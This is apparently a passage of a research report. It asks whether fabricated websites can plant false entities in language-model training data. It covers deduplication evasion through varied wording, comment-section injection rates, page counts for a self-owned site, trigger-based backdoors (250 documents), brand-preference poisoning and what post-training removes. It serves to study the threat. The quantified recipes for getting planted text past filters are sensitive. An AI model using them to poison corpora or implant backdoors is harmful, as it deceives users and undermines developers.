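Much of the web is copied text, and developers remove the copies to avoid wasting training on them. Deleting exact duplicates alone reduced the Beam corpus from 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Fuzzy deduplication also removes documents that are nearly the same. Someone who puts one description of Tarnwick on a thousand pages may therefore end up with a single copy in the corpus. Deduplication should also catch the Burke Institute's copied articles, but it compares wording and not authorship, so it could keep the institute's copy and delete the original.

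Deduplication is much less effective when every page has different wording. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested this with an invented food called Heritage Pie, supposedly an Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They wanted to let copyright owners hide such inventions in their web pages and later test whether a model had learned them, which would show that its developer had used the pages. They had a language model write 25 different documents about the pie, each about 100 tokens long, and added them to 10 million tokens from Dolma, an earlier corpus in the same series as Dolma 3.

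The exact filter in this experiment looked for long passages shared between documents, typically 50 words or more. The longest phrase that the pie documents had in common was five words, "The Heritage Pie is a", so the filter left them alone. By contrast, it removed about half of a comparison set in which the same 100-token passage appeared 25 times. The fuzzy filter measured the similarity of two documents as

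similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

and treated a score above 0.8 as a duplicate. The highest score between any two pie documents was 0.48.

Cui and colleagues also tried what they call an adversarial filter, designed to find planted text. Their adversary is a developer trying to hide the use of copyrighted pages, but a developer trying to remove fabricated entities would face the same task. They counted how often each short run of words appeared in the data and used a language model to measure how predictable it was. Repeated passages and random strings stood out clearly from ordinary text, but the pie documents did not.

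The adversarial result is weaker than the other two. Cui and colleagues compared distributions of word sequences and concluded that removing the pie documents would also discard a lot of ordinary text. A filter that used other information, such as how many independent sites mention the pie, might do better. They also did not test a quality classifier. Still, the experiment is the closest available match to the case of a fabricated entity, and the varied wording that protected the pie documents is now easy to produce.

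Some developers add a last step in which a language model rewrites web text into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages in which they had planted four kinds of text. The pages had already passed all the filters, and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting almost completely removed the two most artificial kinds, leaving random characters in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0%. In a third kind, which paired harmful answers with a trigger string, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

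The fourth kind, false-preference claims, is the most relevant to fabricated entities. These claims assert in ordinary language that one company or product is better than a rival, and they survived in 65.3% of documents. An invented institute's claims are also ordinary sentences, so they would probably survive at a broadly similar rate, although nobody has tested that. Those that do may even become more convincing, because the rewriting model was told to write like an encyclopaedia.

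### Earlier attacks on known sources

Early research on planting text in training data targeted sources that an attacker could predict. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated two attacks. The first targeted datasets published as lists of web addresses, which left each developer to download the content later. If a listed domain had expired, anyone could buy it and serve different content from what the dataset's makers had seen. The second targeted Wikipedia, which developers usually copy from periodic snapshots. A false edit made just before a snapshot would remain in that copy even if volunteers corrected the live article minutes later.

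The first attack no longer works in the same way on the main text corpora. FineWeb and Dolma 3 contain text from Common Crawl's archive, and buying an expired domain today does not change a page that the crawler saved years ago. The purchase can still affect future crawls. Old links still point to the domain, so the new owner would inherit some or all of its harmonic centrality and avoid the main problem of a new site.

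Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a very large training corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for that corpus. A single false Wikipedia article could still matter, but an attacker who wants to get many documents into the corpus has more opportunity elsewhere on the web. Graf and colleagues set out to measure how easily text placed there would enter the corpus.

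### The HALFLIFE estimate

They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion probability for text that an outsider places on other people's pages, and they applied it to comment sections. Such comments could help someone who is inventing an institute, because they appear on sites that the crawler already visits. The formula is the product described earlier, of the probabilities of getting text onto a page, having it captured and getting it past the filters:

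P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to pages that have passed the earlier stages.

Graf and colleagues searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for signs of a comment system. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites, but to check that real comments would appear in the page code, they posted some on private test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data.

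| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Comment section detected | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together passed 5.5% of the pages that reached them, and the final inclusion probability is about 0.13%. A deduplication filter made no difference. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the same filters, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. The filtering results therefore depended mainly on the pages and hardly at all on what the comments claimed.

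At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison is loose because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl and compares a share of crawled pages with a share of documents already in the corpus.

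The 3.4% probably overestimates the share of pages where an attacker could post. It counts all pages with detected comments, and some of these would require an account, block automated posts or have moderators who delete them. In a separate breakdown by platform, whose totals don't match this sample, only about 23% of comment pages had a form that anyone could use without an account. Applying that percentage here would reduce the final figure from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

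The filtering rate comes from a single open pipeline, so it could be too high or too low. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% of the ordinary Common Crawl pages that passed the paper's language test, while C4's kept 46.8%. The largest AI companies do not publish their filters, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate for their models.

### A site that its operator owns

The owner of the Tarnwick site has no need of comment sections, so only the crawler and the filters stand in the way. If the crawler fetches the pages and 5.5% of them survive filtering, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes

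250 / 0.055 ≈ 4,500 pages.

Graf and colleagues measured the 5.5% survival rate on pages with comments, many of them blog posts in various languages, so it may not apply to an institute's website. It is probably too low for an English site, because six in ten of the pages that reached the language filters failed there, and nearly all English articles would pass. Without that stage, the survival rate is 0.288 × 0.471, or about 13.6%, and the requirement falls to roughly 1,800 pages. This assumes that English pages pass the rule-based filters at the same rate as others, which the published figures do not show.

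The bigger unknown is whether the crawler would fetch 4,500 pages from one new site. The August 2026 crawl averages about 65 pages per domain, and large sites with many links raise that average. At 65 pages each, about 70 sites would be needed to supply 4,500 pages in a single crawl. An operator of a large network may own that many, but most influence campaigns build only one institute. Later crawls could add more pages from the same site, but deduplication would remove most repeated copies of the same page.

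No published study has measured what share of a new, unlinked site's pages Common Crawl fetches, and for many such sites the share may be zero. The Hanover Institute's site is more likely to be crawled than most, since news coverage may have given it links from well-connected sites. If a crawler fetched all of its first 100 or so reports and filtering kept 5.5% to 13.6% of them, about 6 to 14 would end up in a training corpus.

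## How a model learns facts about an entity during pretraining

Suppose ten pages about the Tarnwick Institute pass the filters for a corpus of a trillion tokens. Nearly all training batches, which often hold several million tokens each, contain nothing about Tarnwick. When a batch includes one of the ten pages, the weights shift so that the words on that page become slightly more probable. Later batches, on subjects such as football or tax law, change many of the same weights and undo part of this gain. The balance between these gains and losses determines whether the finished model can produce the institute's location.

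### Following one fact through training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both sides of this balance. They used OLMo, an earlier model in the same open series as Olmo 3, whose developers had published partly trained versions (checkpoints) and the exact order of the training data. Chang and colleagues resumed training from these checkpoints and inserted passages about nonexistent entities.

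GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a Prime Minister Zorgon and a deputy called Calidus. Forty of the passages appeared once in the model's training, another 40 appeared ten times with identical wording, and the last 40 appeared ten times with new wording each time. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart, and each step processed about 4 million tokens. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 more steps without the passages.

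Chang and colleagues tested the model with 15 incomplete sentences for each passage. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. They recorded the log probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that the model gave to the right ending. A rise of 0.69 means that the probability doubled.

An encounter takes several steps to have its full effect, because the optimisation procedure carries part of each adjustment over into the next steps. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log probability within 50 steps of each encounter. Effectivity is the rise from just before the encounter to that peak:

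*E(q, i)* = ℓ(*q*; peak after encounter *i*) − ℓ(*q*; just before encounter *i*)

Here *q* is the test sentence and ℓ is the log probability of its right ending. Retainability is the fraction of the total rise that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

*R(q, t)* = [ℓ(*q*; *t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(*q*; before the first encounter)] / [ℓ(*q*; last peak) − ℓ(*q*; before the first encounter)]

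It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model is back where it was before it met the passage.

After every encounter, the probability jumped visibly and then declined. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined information. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights) gained more per encounter than one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on about 170 billion, even when both used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. A model therefore doesn't pick up facts faster as pretraining goes on. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training on more varied text helps instead because more facts appear often enough for the model to retain them. They didn't ask the models to write answers, so their results show how probabilities change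 but not when a user would notice.

### How quickly the gain fades

Retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, tested on paraphrased sentences, each tenfold increase in steps removed about a quarter of the original gain, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Because retainability is a fraction of a log probability, this straight line means that the probability falls as a power of time, the power law that Chang and colleagues report.

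They extended the line to the point where none of the gain would remain. For the same model and test sentences, that point came after about 90 billion tokens, or roughly 21,000 steps, if their logarithms are in base 10, the only base that fits the measured slopes. They argue that if a fact reappears less often than this, the model loses each gain before the next one and will never learn the fact, however long it trains. They call this interval the learnability threshold.

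If the threshold is right, a fact would have to appear about 11 times, evenly spread, in a trillion-token corpus, and about 110 times in a corpus of ten trillion. That frequency would only be enough for some of each gain to survive until the next encounter, and a model would need far more appearances before it could state the fact. The 6 to 14 Hanover Institute reports that might reach a corpus are near this minimum for the smaller corpus and well below it for the larger. The threshold is a rough estimate, because the researchers measured forgetting for only 1,500 steps and extrapolated about 14 times further. It also depends on the training set-up, and dropped to around 3 billion tokens with batches one sixteenth the size.

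An invented example shows how much the interval between encounters matters. The right word starts at a probability of 0.01%, and each encounter doubles its probability. Each gain fades separately, with a fraction 1 − 0.25 × log₁₀ *t* left after *t* steps, so nothing remains of it after 10,000 steps. Training has gone on long enough that old gains disappear as fast as new ones arrive.

| Steps between encounters | Sum of what remains of earlier gains | Probability just before the next encounter |
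|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 doublings | About 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 doublings | About 0.018% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

In the middle row, the latest gain is 1,000 steps old and retains 0.25 of its original size, the one before it retains 0.17, and the remaining fractions of all the gains add up to 0.86. If the fact appears ten times as often, its probability rises about 800-fold, because successive doublings multiply together. In this example the probability levels off however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues instead expect the gains to keep accumulating for any fact that recurs within the threshold, but ten encounters were too few to show whether they do.

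They also found that identical copies produced a bigger jump than reworded passages, but the jump faded faster, so the two groups ended at a similar level. This could help explain why deduplication improves models. The finding is less secure than the others, though. In the larger model's main runs, the jump from identical copies faded faster in seven of nine comparisons, but the smaller model showed the reverse at one checkpoint, and the difference disappeared with small batches.

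### Later evidence on repetition and thresholds

Newer experiments confirm that repetition matters and that models forget, but they complicate the idea of a single threshold. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 2,048 invented facts, mostly about companies, podcasts and products with made-up names. Each fact appeared in varied documents of about 20 tokens. English accuracy on four-option questions rose from 34% to 96% as exposures increased. It rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and hardly at all beyond about 1,000.

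These models had 360 million parameters and trained on only 7.2 billion tokens, so a fact with 300 exposures appeared about every 15 steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether the number of exposures or the interval between them made the difference. Picking the right option is also easier than answering an open question. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), recognising a fact and recalling it emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

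Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharp threshold in the share of training text that biographies must make up before a model learns them. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the models learned almost none of them. Accuracy climbed steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after training for 16 times as long, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

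Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for space in the weights. A model with limited capacity reduces its overall error most by storing whatever helps with the most text, and a rare fact helps with very little. For a model with *M* parameters, their theory predicts a minimum frequency of

*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1)

where α describes how fast prediction error on web text falls as models grow. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text.

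A language model probably has enough capacity to store the facts about one invented institute. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. How often the institute's facts recur matters more. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. When they dropped half of the people, so that each of the rest appeared twice as often, the model learned about 37% of the facts in the original set. By the same logic, a campaign that repeats one claim about one institute is more likely to succeed than one that spreads the same number of pages over a hundred institutes.

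The smooth curve that Gaber and colleagues found and the sharp threshold may both be right, since 2,048 short facts take up far less space than hundreds of thousands of biographies. Gu and colleagues' result supports the view that frequency matters more than the number of exposures. Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments are harder to reconcile with that view, because the number of documents they needed barely depended on corpus size.

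When a fact appears in training also affects whether the model retains it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models entirely on invented biographies and saw three phases. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common, then stopped improving for a long stretch, and finally learned facts about individuals. During the plateau they developed the internal mechanism for retrieving a fact from a name, and the finished models retained little of the facts they had seen before that mechanism formed. Zucchet and colleagues also found that new individuals became easier to learn as training went on, which Chang and colleagues did not see in OLMo. The difference may arise because OLMo had already developed the mechanism by the earliest checkpoint in the 2024 study.

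Learning new facts also damages a model's knowledge of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on a new set of people, performance on the original set collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly helped. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from a theoretical analysis that some standard remedies don't change the underlying tendency to forget. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that frequency alone could not explain which ones the models learned and forgot. Its models acquired the most facts in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest.

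Repeating a fact also has less effect when the question is in another language. For Gaber and colleagues' small models, training on a fact in Arabic helped with English questions only about 1% as much as training on it in English. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 6%. A network of French or Russian sites may therefore do little to change a model's answers in English, although nobody has tested this on the largest models.

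### Why varied wording makes a fact usable

A model can learn to recite a sentence about Tarnwick and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the basic version, each person had one biography, which gave six facts in a fixed order. After pretraining models on all the biographies, the researchers trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, regardless of model size or training length. It rose markedly when each person had several biographies that differed in wording or sentence order.

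Suppose every page says "The Tarnwick Institute, founded in Leeds in 2019, tests household water filters." The model can then learn to predict "water filters" from all the words before it. A question such as "What does the Tarnwick Institute test?" includes the name but not Leeds or 2019, so the learned pattern doesn't apply. If some pages follow the name with the filters and others with the founder, only the name reliably comes before the fact, and training ties the fact to the name.

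Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by examining the models' internal activity. In models trained on varied text, they could recover a person's employer or birthplace from the activity at the person's name, whereas in models trained on uniform text, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes related experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns during pretraining.

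Varied wording therefore gets more of a fabricated entity's pages past deduplication, as it did for Heritage Pie, and makes their claims easier for a model to use in an answer. Developers who rewrite web text before training may unintentionally add more variety. But a hundred varied reports don't necessarily teach a model much about their publisher. If the Hanover Institute's reports discuss Gaza in many ways but mention the institute only in a standard line, the model gets many chances to learn the claims about Gaza and few to learn anything usable about the institute.

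Models can learn to answer questions about an entity more easily from a real corpus than in the basic experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions and answers about half of the people in the pretraining data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Web text also contains many questions and answers. They further found that including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, improved answers about the rest. Similarly, a lot of text about real think tanks could help a model answer questions about an invented one it has read little about.

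*FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on text about invented events and found that the most succinct, declarative wording might not lead to the fastest learning. But Gu and colleagues increased the number of biographies learned up to 20-fold by adding compressed entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the total amount of biographical text constant, so the short entries also made each fact appear more often, which probably explains most of the improvement.

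### Obscure organisations that do exist

A model learns about real and invented organisations in the same way. Suppose a real water charity in Leeds and the invented Tarnwick Institute each have ten pages in the corpus, with equally varied wording. The model trains on both about equally, so it will learn about the charity roughly as poorly as it learns about the institute. Such rarely mentioned facts are called the long tail.

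Recent models still have this weakness. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on new Korean words. In the pooled results, accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a word's mentions in a reference corpus, and by a further 3.5 points for each year the word had been in use. Among words taken from expert reports, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on those first recorded in 2020 and 41% on those first recorded in 2024. The study tested words, not organisations, and its reference corpus only approximates the models' training data. Still, a real institute founded this year would also be new and rarely mentioned, as would a fabricated one.

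*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides the closest comparison between rare and nonexistent entities. Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Polish Amarante municipal election", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a corpus of over 2 trillion tokens. They asked models about these names, about real entities with at most 15 mentions in Dolma, and about real entities with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated strongly with the rate for rare entities (0.755) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.322).

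The correlation suggests that a model learns almost nothing about an entity from a handful of mentions, though it doesn't mean that models declined to answer equally often in both cases. A model's vague answers about an institute therefore can't establish that the institute is invented.

### Names the model has never met

Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models learned facts about individuals in the training text, the models also began to hallucinate, making confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. These predictions were less confident than those about people in the text. The mechanism that retrieves facts from a name evidently returns an answer even when the model has learned nothing about that name.

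The answers users see depend heavily on the question. Jung and Gonen tested models without web search. Some of their questions asked whether a thing exists, and others assumed that it does and asked for its meaning, date or place. They counted any reply that didn't decline to answer as a hallucination.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
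| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

These rates are for invented entities such as festivals, elections and conferences. GPT-OSS almost always denied that they existed when asked directly, but usually named a place when the question assumed they did. The score *p(e)*, which Nutter and colleagues compute from a direct question about existence, might therefore not reflect how a model behaves when a user asks where the Tarnwick Institute is.

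Larger models weren't reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave a place for 36% of the invented entities, compared with 4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

Much of the variation between models reflects how willing they are to say that they don't know, which post-training can change. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks about real entities, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of them. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on about 59%, because Llama declined more often. Caution can also leave many questions unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. Refusals can contain mistakes too. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found false or invented information about related things in 17%.

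Testing whether a fabricated website changed a model's answers therefore requires a comparison with a model that never saw the site. The final score alone can be misleading. In Gaber and colleagues' second set of invented facts, about people with common first and last names, the models scored about 60% before any exposure, possibly because real people share those names or because the questions were easy to guess. Similarly, a chatbot that places the Tarnwick Institute in Britain may have guessed from the name. If it also gives the founder's name and the founding year as they appear on the site, the site is a much more likely source.

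## How many documents it takes to change what a model says

Researchers can measure the effect of planted documents by training one model with them and another without. Such experiments have produced evidence for two different rules. One is that the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus, in which case every unrelated page dilutes the false ones and the models with the most training text are the hardest to influence. The other is that only the number of documents matters. A large corpus would then give no protection, and might even be easier to poison because it includes more of the web.

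Earlier work mostly assumed that the effect of planted text depended on its share of the training data. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that planting text at a rate of 0.1% could install several harmful behaviours. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, as Souly and colleagues point out. Developers normally give larger models more text, and 0.1% of a large model's corpus is far more than an attacker could easily supply.

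### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier research recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They tested 100, 250 and 500 planted documents in every set-up and ran each combination with three random seeds.

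Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, since the text was noticeably degraded at that level. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

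The 250 documents (420,000 tokens) made up a share of the standard corpus about 22 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also emerged after each model had trained on a similar number of planted documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many planted texts the model had seen. The model needed more of them only when many fell in the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, so ten texts spread over ten batches would teach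 it more than ten texts in one batch. This matters little for an institute's website, because its pages would rarely share a batch in a large shuffled corpus.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. Training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

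These experiments trained models to produce gibberish, change language or comply with harmful requests, not to hold a false belief. In the main experiment any gibberish would do, so the model only had to learn that normal text ends at the trigger. To describe the Tarnwick Institute, it would have to produce specific words about a specific name. Souly and colleagues class gibberish as a trivial case, in which the trigger makes the output collapse. Belief manipulation is one of only two attacks on their list that they do not class as trivial. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

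The figure of 250 has nevertheless spread as a general rule. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation of Russian propaganda in training data, cites the experiment as showing that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of language models. This is correct for prompts that contain the trigger, but it does not follow that 250 pages about an invented institute would change the answer to an ordinary question.

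### Preferences between real brands

The texts that Graf and colleagues planted are closer to what a fabricated website might contain. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short texts for each pair, all favouring the first company. They put 40 of each pair's texts in the training data and used the other 20 as the test. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted texts made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

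The score is how often a model prefers the planted company in a name-swapping test like the one with HP and Epson. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without the planted texts scored 52.5%, close to chance. The score rose to 63.7% at the lowest poison rate and 71.5% at the highest.

Graf and colleagues report their results by the share of the corpus that was planted. Multiplying each share by the size of the corpus gives the approximate number of planted tokens, which lets us compare the two rules. The table lists ten of their 15 combinations of model and share, ordered by number of planted tokens. Shifts are in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

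| Model size | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
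| 1.3B | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 150M | 0.1% | 6 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 1.3B | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. The 65M model at 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% trained on nearly the same amount of planted text, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite a tenfold difference in share. The same two models match again at around 2.7 million planted tokens. In contrast, the shifts in the three rows at 0.001% range from 3.0 to 11.2 points. However, the two models differ by almost 5 points at around 550,000 planted tokens. Above a few million, the shift levels off near 20 points, so the largest doses don't show whether number or share is the better predictor.

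This comparison extends the case for a constant number of documents from gibberish to claims about companies, but it also shows that the effect can be much weaker. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made a 13-billion-parameter model break down completely after the trigger. The 1.3B model at the lowest rate trained on slightly more planted text than those documents contained, but its forced choice between two brands moved by only 11 points.

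The number of documents also depends on how long each one is and whether repeated copies count. At roughly 50 tokens per text, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 texts, so each of the 40 planted texts must have appeared about 260 times. A campaign could reach the same number of tokens with a few hundred long reports or 10,000 short comments. If each copy were a separate web page, deduplication would remove most of them.

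### An invented food in a growing corpus

Neither experiment involved an entity that doesn't exist. Cui and colleagues did test one, the dessert Heritage Pie, and their results partly support the share rule. They added documents of about 200 words each to the first 100 million tokens of Dolma and trained models with 160 million parameters on the mixture. To see whether a model had memorised the pie's attributes, they compared its loss (its average prediction error) on a statement of those attributes with its loss on 1,000 altered statements, in which the pie might come from France and contain turkey:

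*z* = (loss on the planted statement − mean loss on the altered ones) / standard deviation of the losses on the altered ones

A score below −1.7 counts as memorisation because a model that had learned nothing about the pie would score that low only about 5% of the time.

The models passed this test at every document length once the corpus contained 256 documents about the pie. The similarity to Souly and colleagues' 250 is mostly a coincidence. The pie documents made up a little under 0.1% of a very small corpus, a share hundreds of times larger than the corresponding share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The test was also easier than answering a question, since a model can pass it by assigning Argentina only a somewhat higher probability than other countries.

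Models memorised the pie more strongly when its description had more separate attributes, and slightly less strongly when the wording was more varied. It made little difference whether the text about the pie was a separate document or part of an existing one. With few documents, results varied considerably between the pie and three other inventions, including a garment and a building, but with more documents all four passed easily. A single minimum number of documents for every kind of fabricated entity is therefore unlikely.

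Cui and colleagues then enlarged the corpus step by step to a billion tokens while keeping the model at 160 million parameters. Memorisation weakened as the corpus grew. In a separate test with the corpus fixed at 100 million tokens, models with 410 million and a billion parameters memorised the pie better than the small one when there were no more than 256 documents.

These two trends could explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stayed constant. In most of their runs, and in all of Graf and colleagues' runs, the model grew along with the corpus. The extra clean text may have weakened the planted text's effect, while the larger model learned more from each planted document. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility, citing earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. They also have some evidence that dilution is weak, since 250 documents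 worked every time in both the half and double runs, which used the same model size but differed fourfold in clean text. But gibberish may be easy enough to learn that a fourfold dilution doesn't matter.

If the two effects do cancel out, the constant number should not hold for small models trained on a great deal of text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open models from Switzerland with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Souly and colleagues' standard runs. By this reasoning, it would need more planted documents than the larger one to learn the same claim from the same corpus.

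Adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of poisoned data, at least in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to use lists of numbers to pass a hidden habit from one model to another, so that the second model answers in German when a prompt contains the name Michael. In one version of the experiment, 5,000 or 9,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the habit, even when training lasted as long as it did with clean data added. Mixing in clean examples made the model answer in German more often. Teaching a hidden habit through numbers is, however, very different from describing an institute in plain words.

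### What post-training removes

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which can weaken the effect of planted text, as the last column of Graf and colleagues' results shows. They fine-tuned their models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text. This reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 11 to 19 points to between 2 and 3. Smaller models kept a larger share of their shift. At the highest poison rate, the 65M model kept about 40% and the 1.3B model about 14%.

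The small remaining shift in the largest model may be partly chance. It was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate and 2.6 at the highest, even though the highest rate supplied 100 times as much planted text. Each score is based on 60 test comparisons, 20 for each pair of companies, so a shift of 2 or 3 points amounts to only one or two comparisons.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The main results come from texts written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which resembles the format of post-training. Graf and colleagues also tried texts with question-and-answer labels and texts with no labels. All three formats worked about equally well before post-training, but afterwards the unlabelled texts had no effect in the 1.3B model (−0.3 points at the highest poison rate). Of the three formats, the unlabelled texts are the most like an institute's web pages, although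 they still consisted of a question followed by an answer.

The model's knowledge of Heritage Pie lasted much better. Cui and colleagues continued training the finished OLMo-7B, which had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, each about 500 words long. The model clearly memorised the pie's attributes, with a *z*-score of −5.4. After fine-tuning on trivia questions, the score was still −4.6, and the model named the attributes correctly in 76.5% of its answers.

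Conditions in the pie experiment were unusually favourable for retention. The pie documents made up about half a per cent of the added text and came at the very end, so the model had almost no time to forget them. The fine-tuning was a single pass through trivia questions in the same format as the final test. An institute's pages would be spread across a far larger corpus, and commercial post-training is much longer and more varied. Still, the pie result shows that post-training doesn't necessarily erase well-learned facts about an invented entity. Graf and colleagues' planted claims, by contrast, concerned real companies, and the corpus contained plenty of other text about them.

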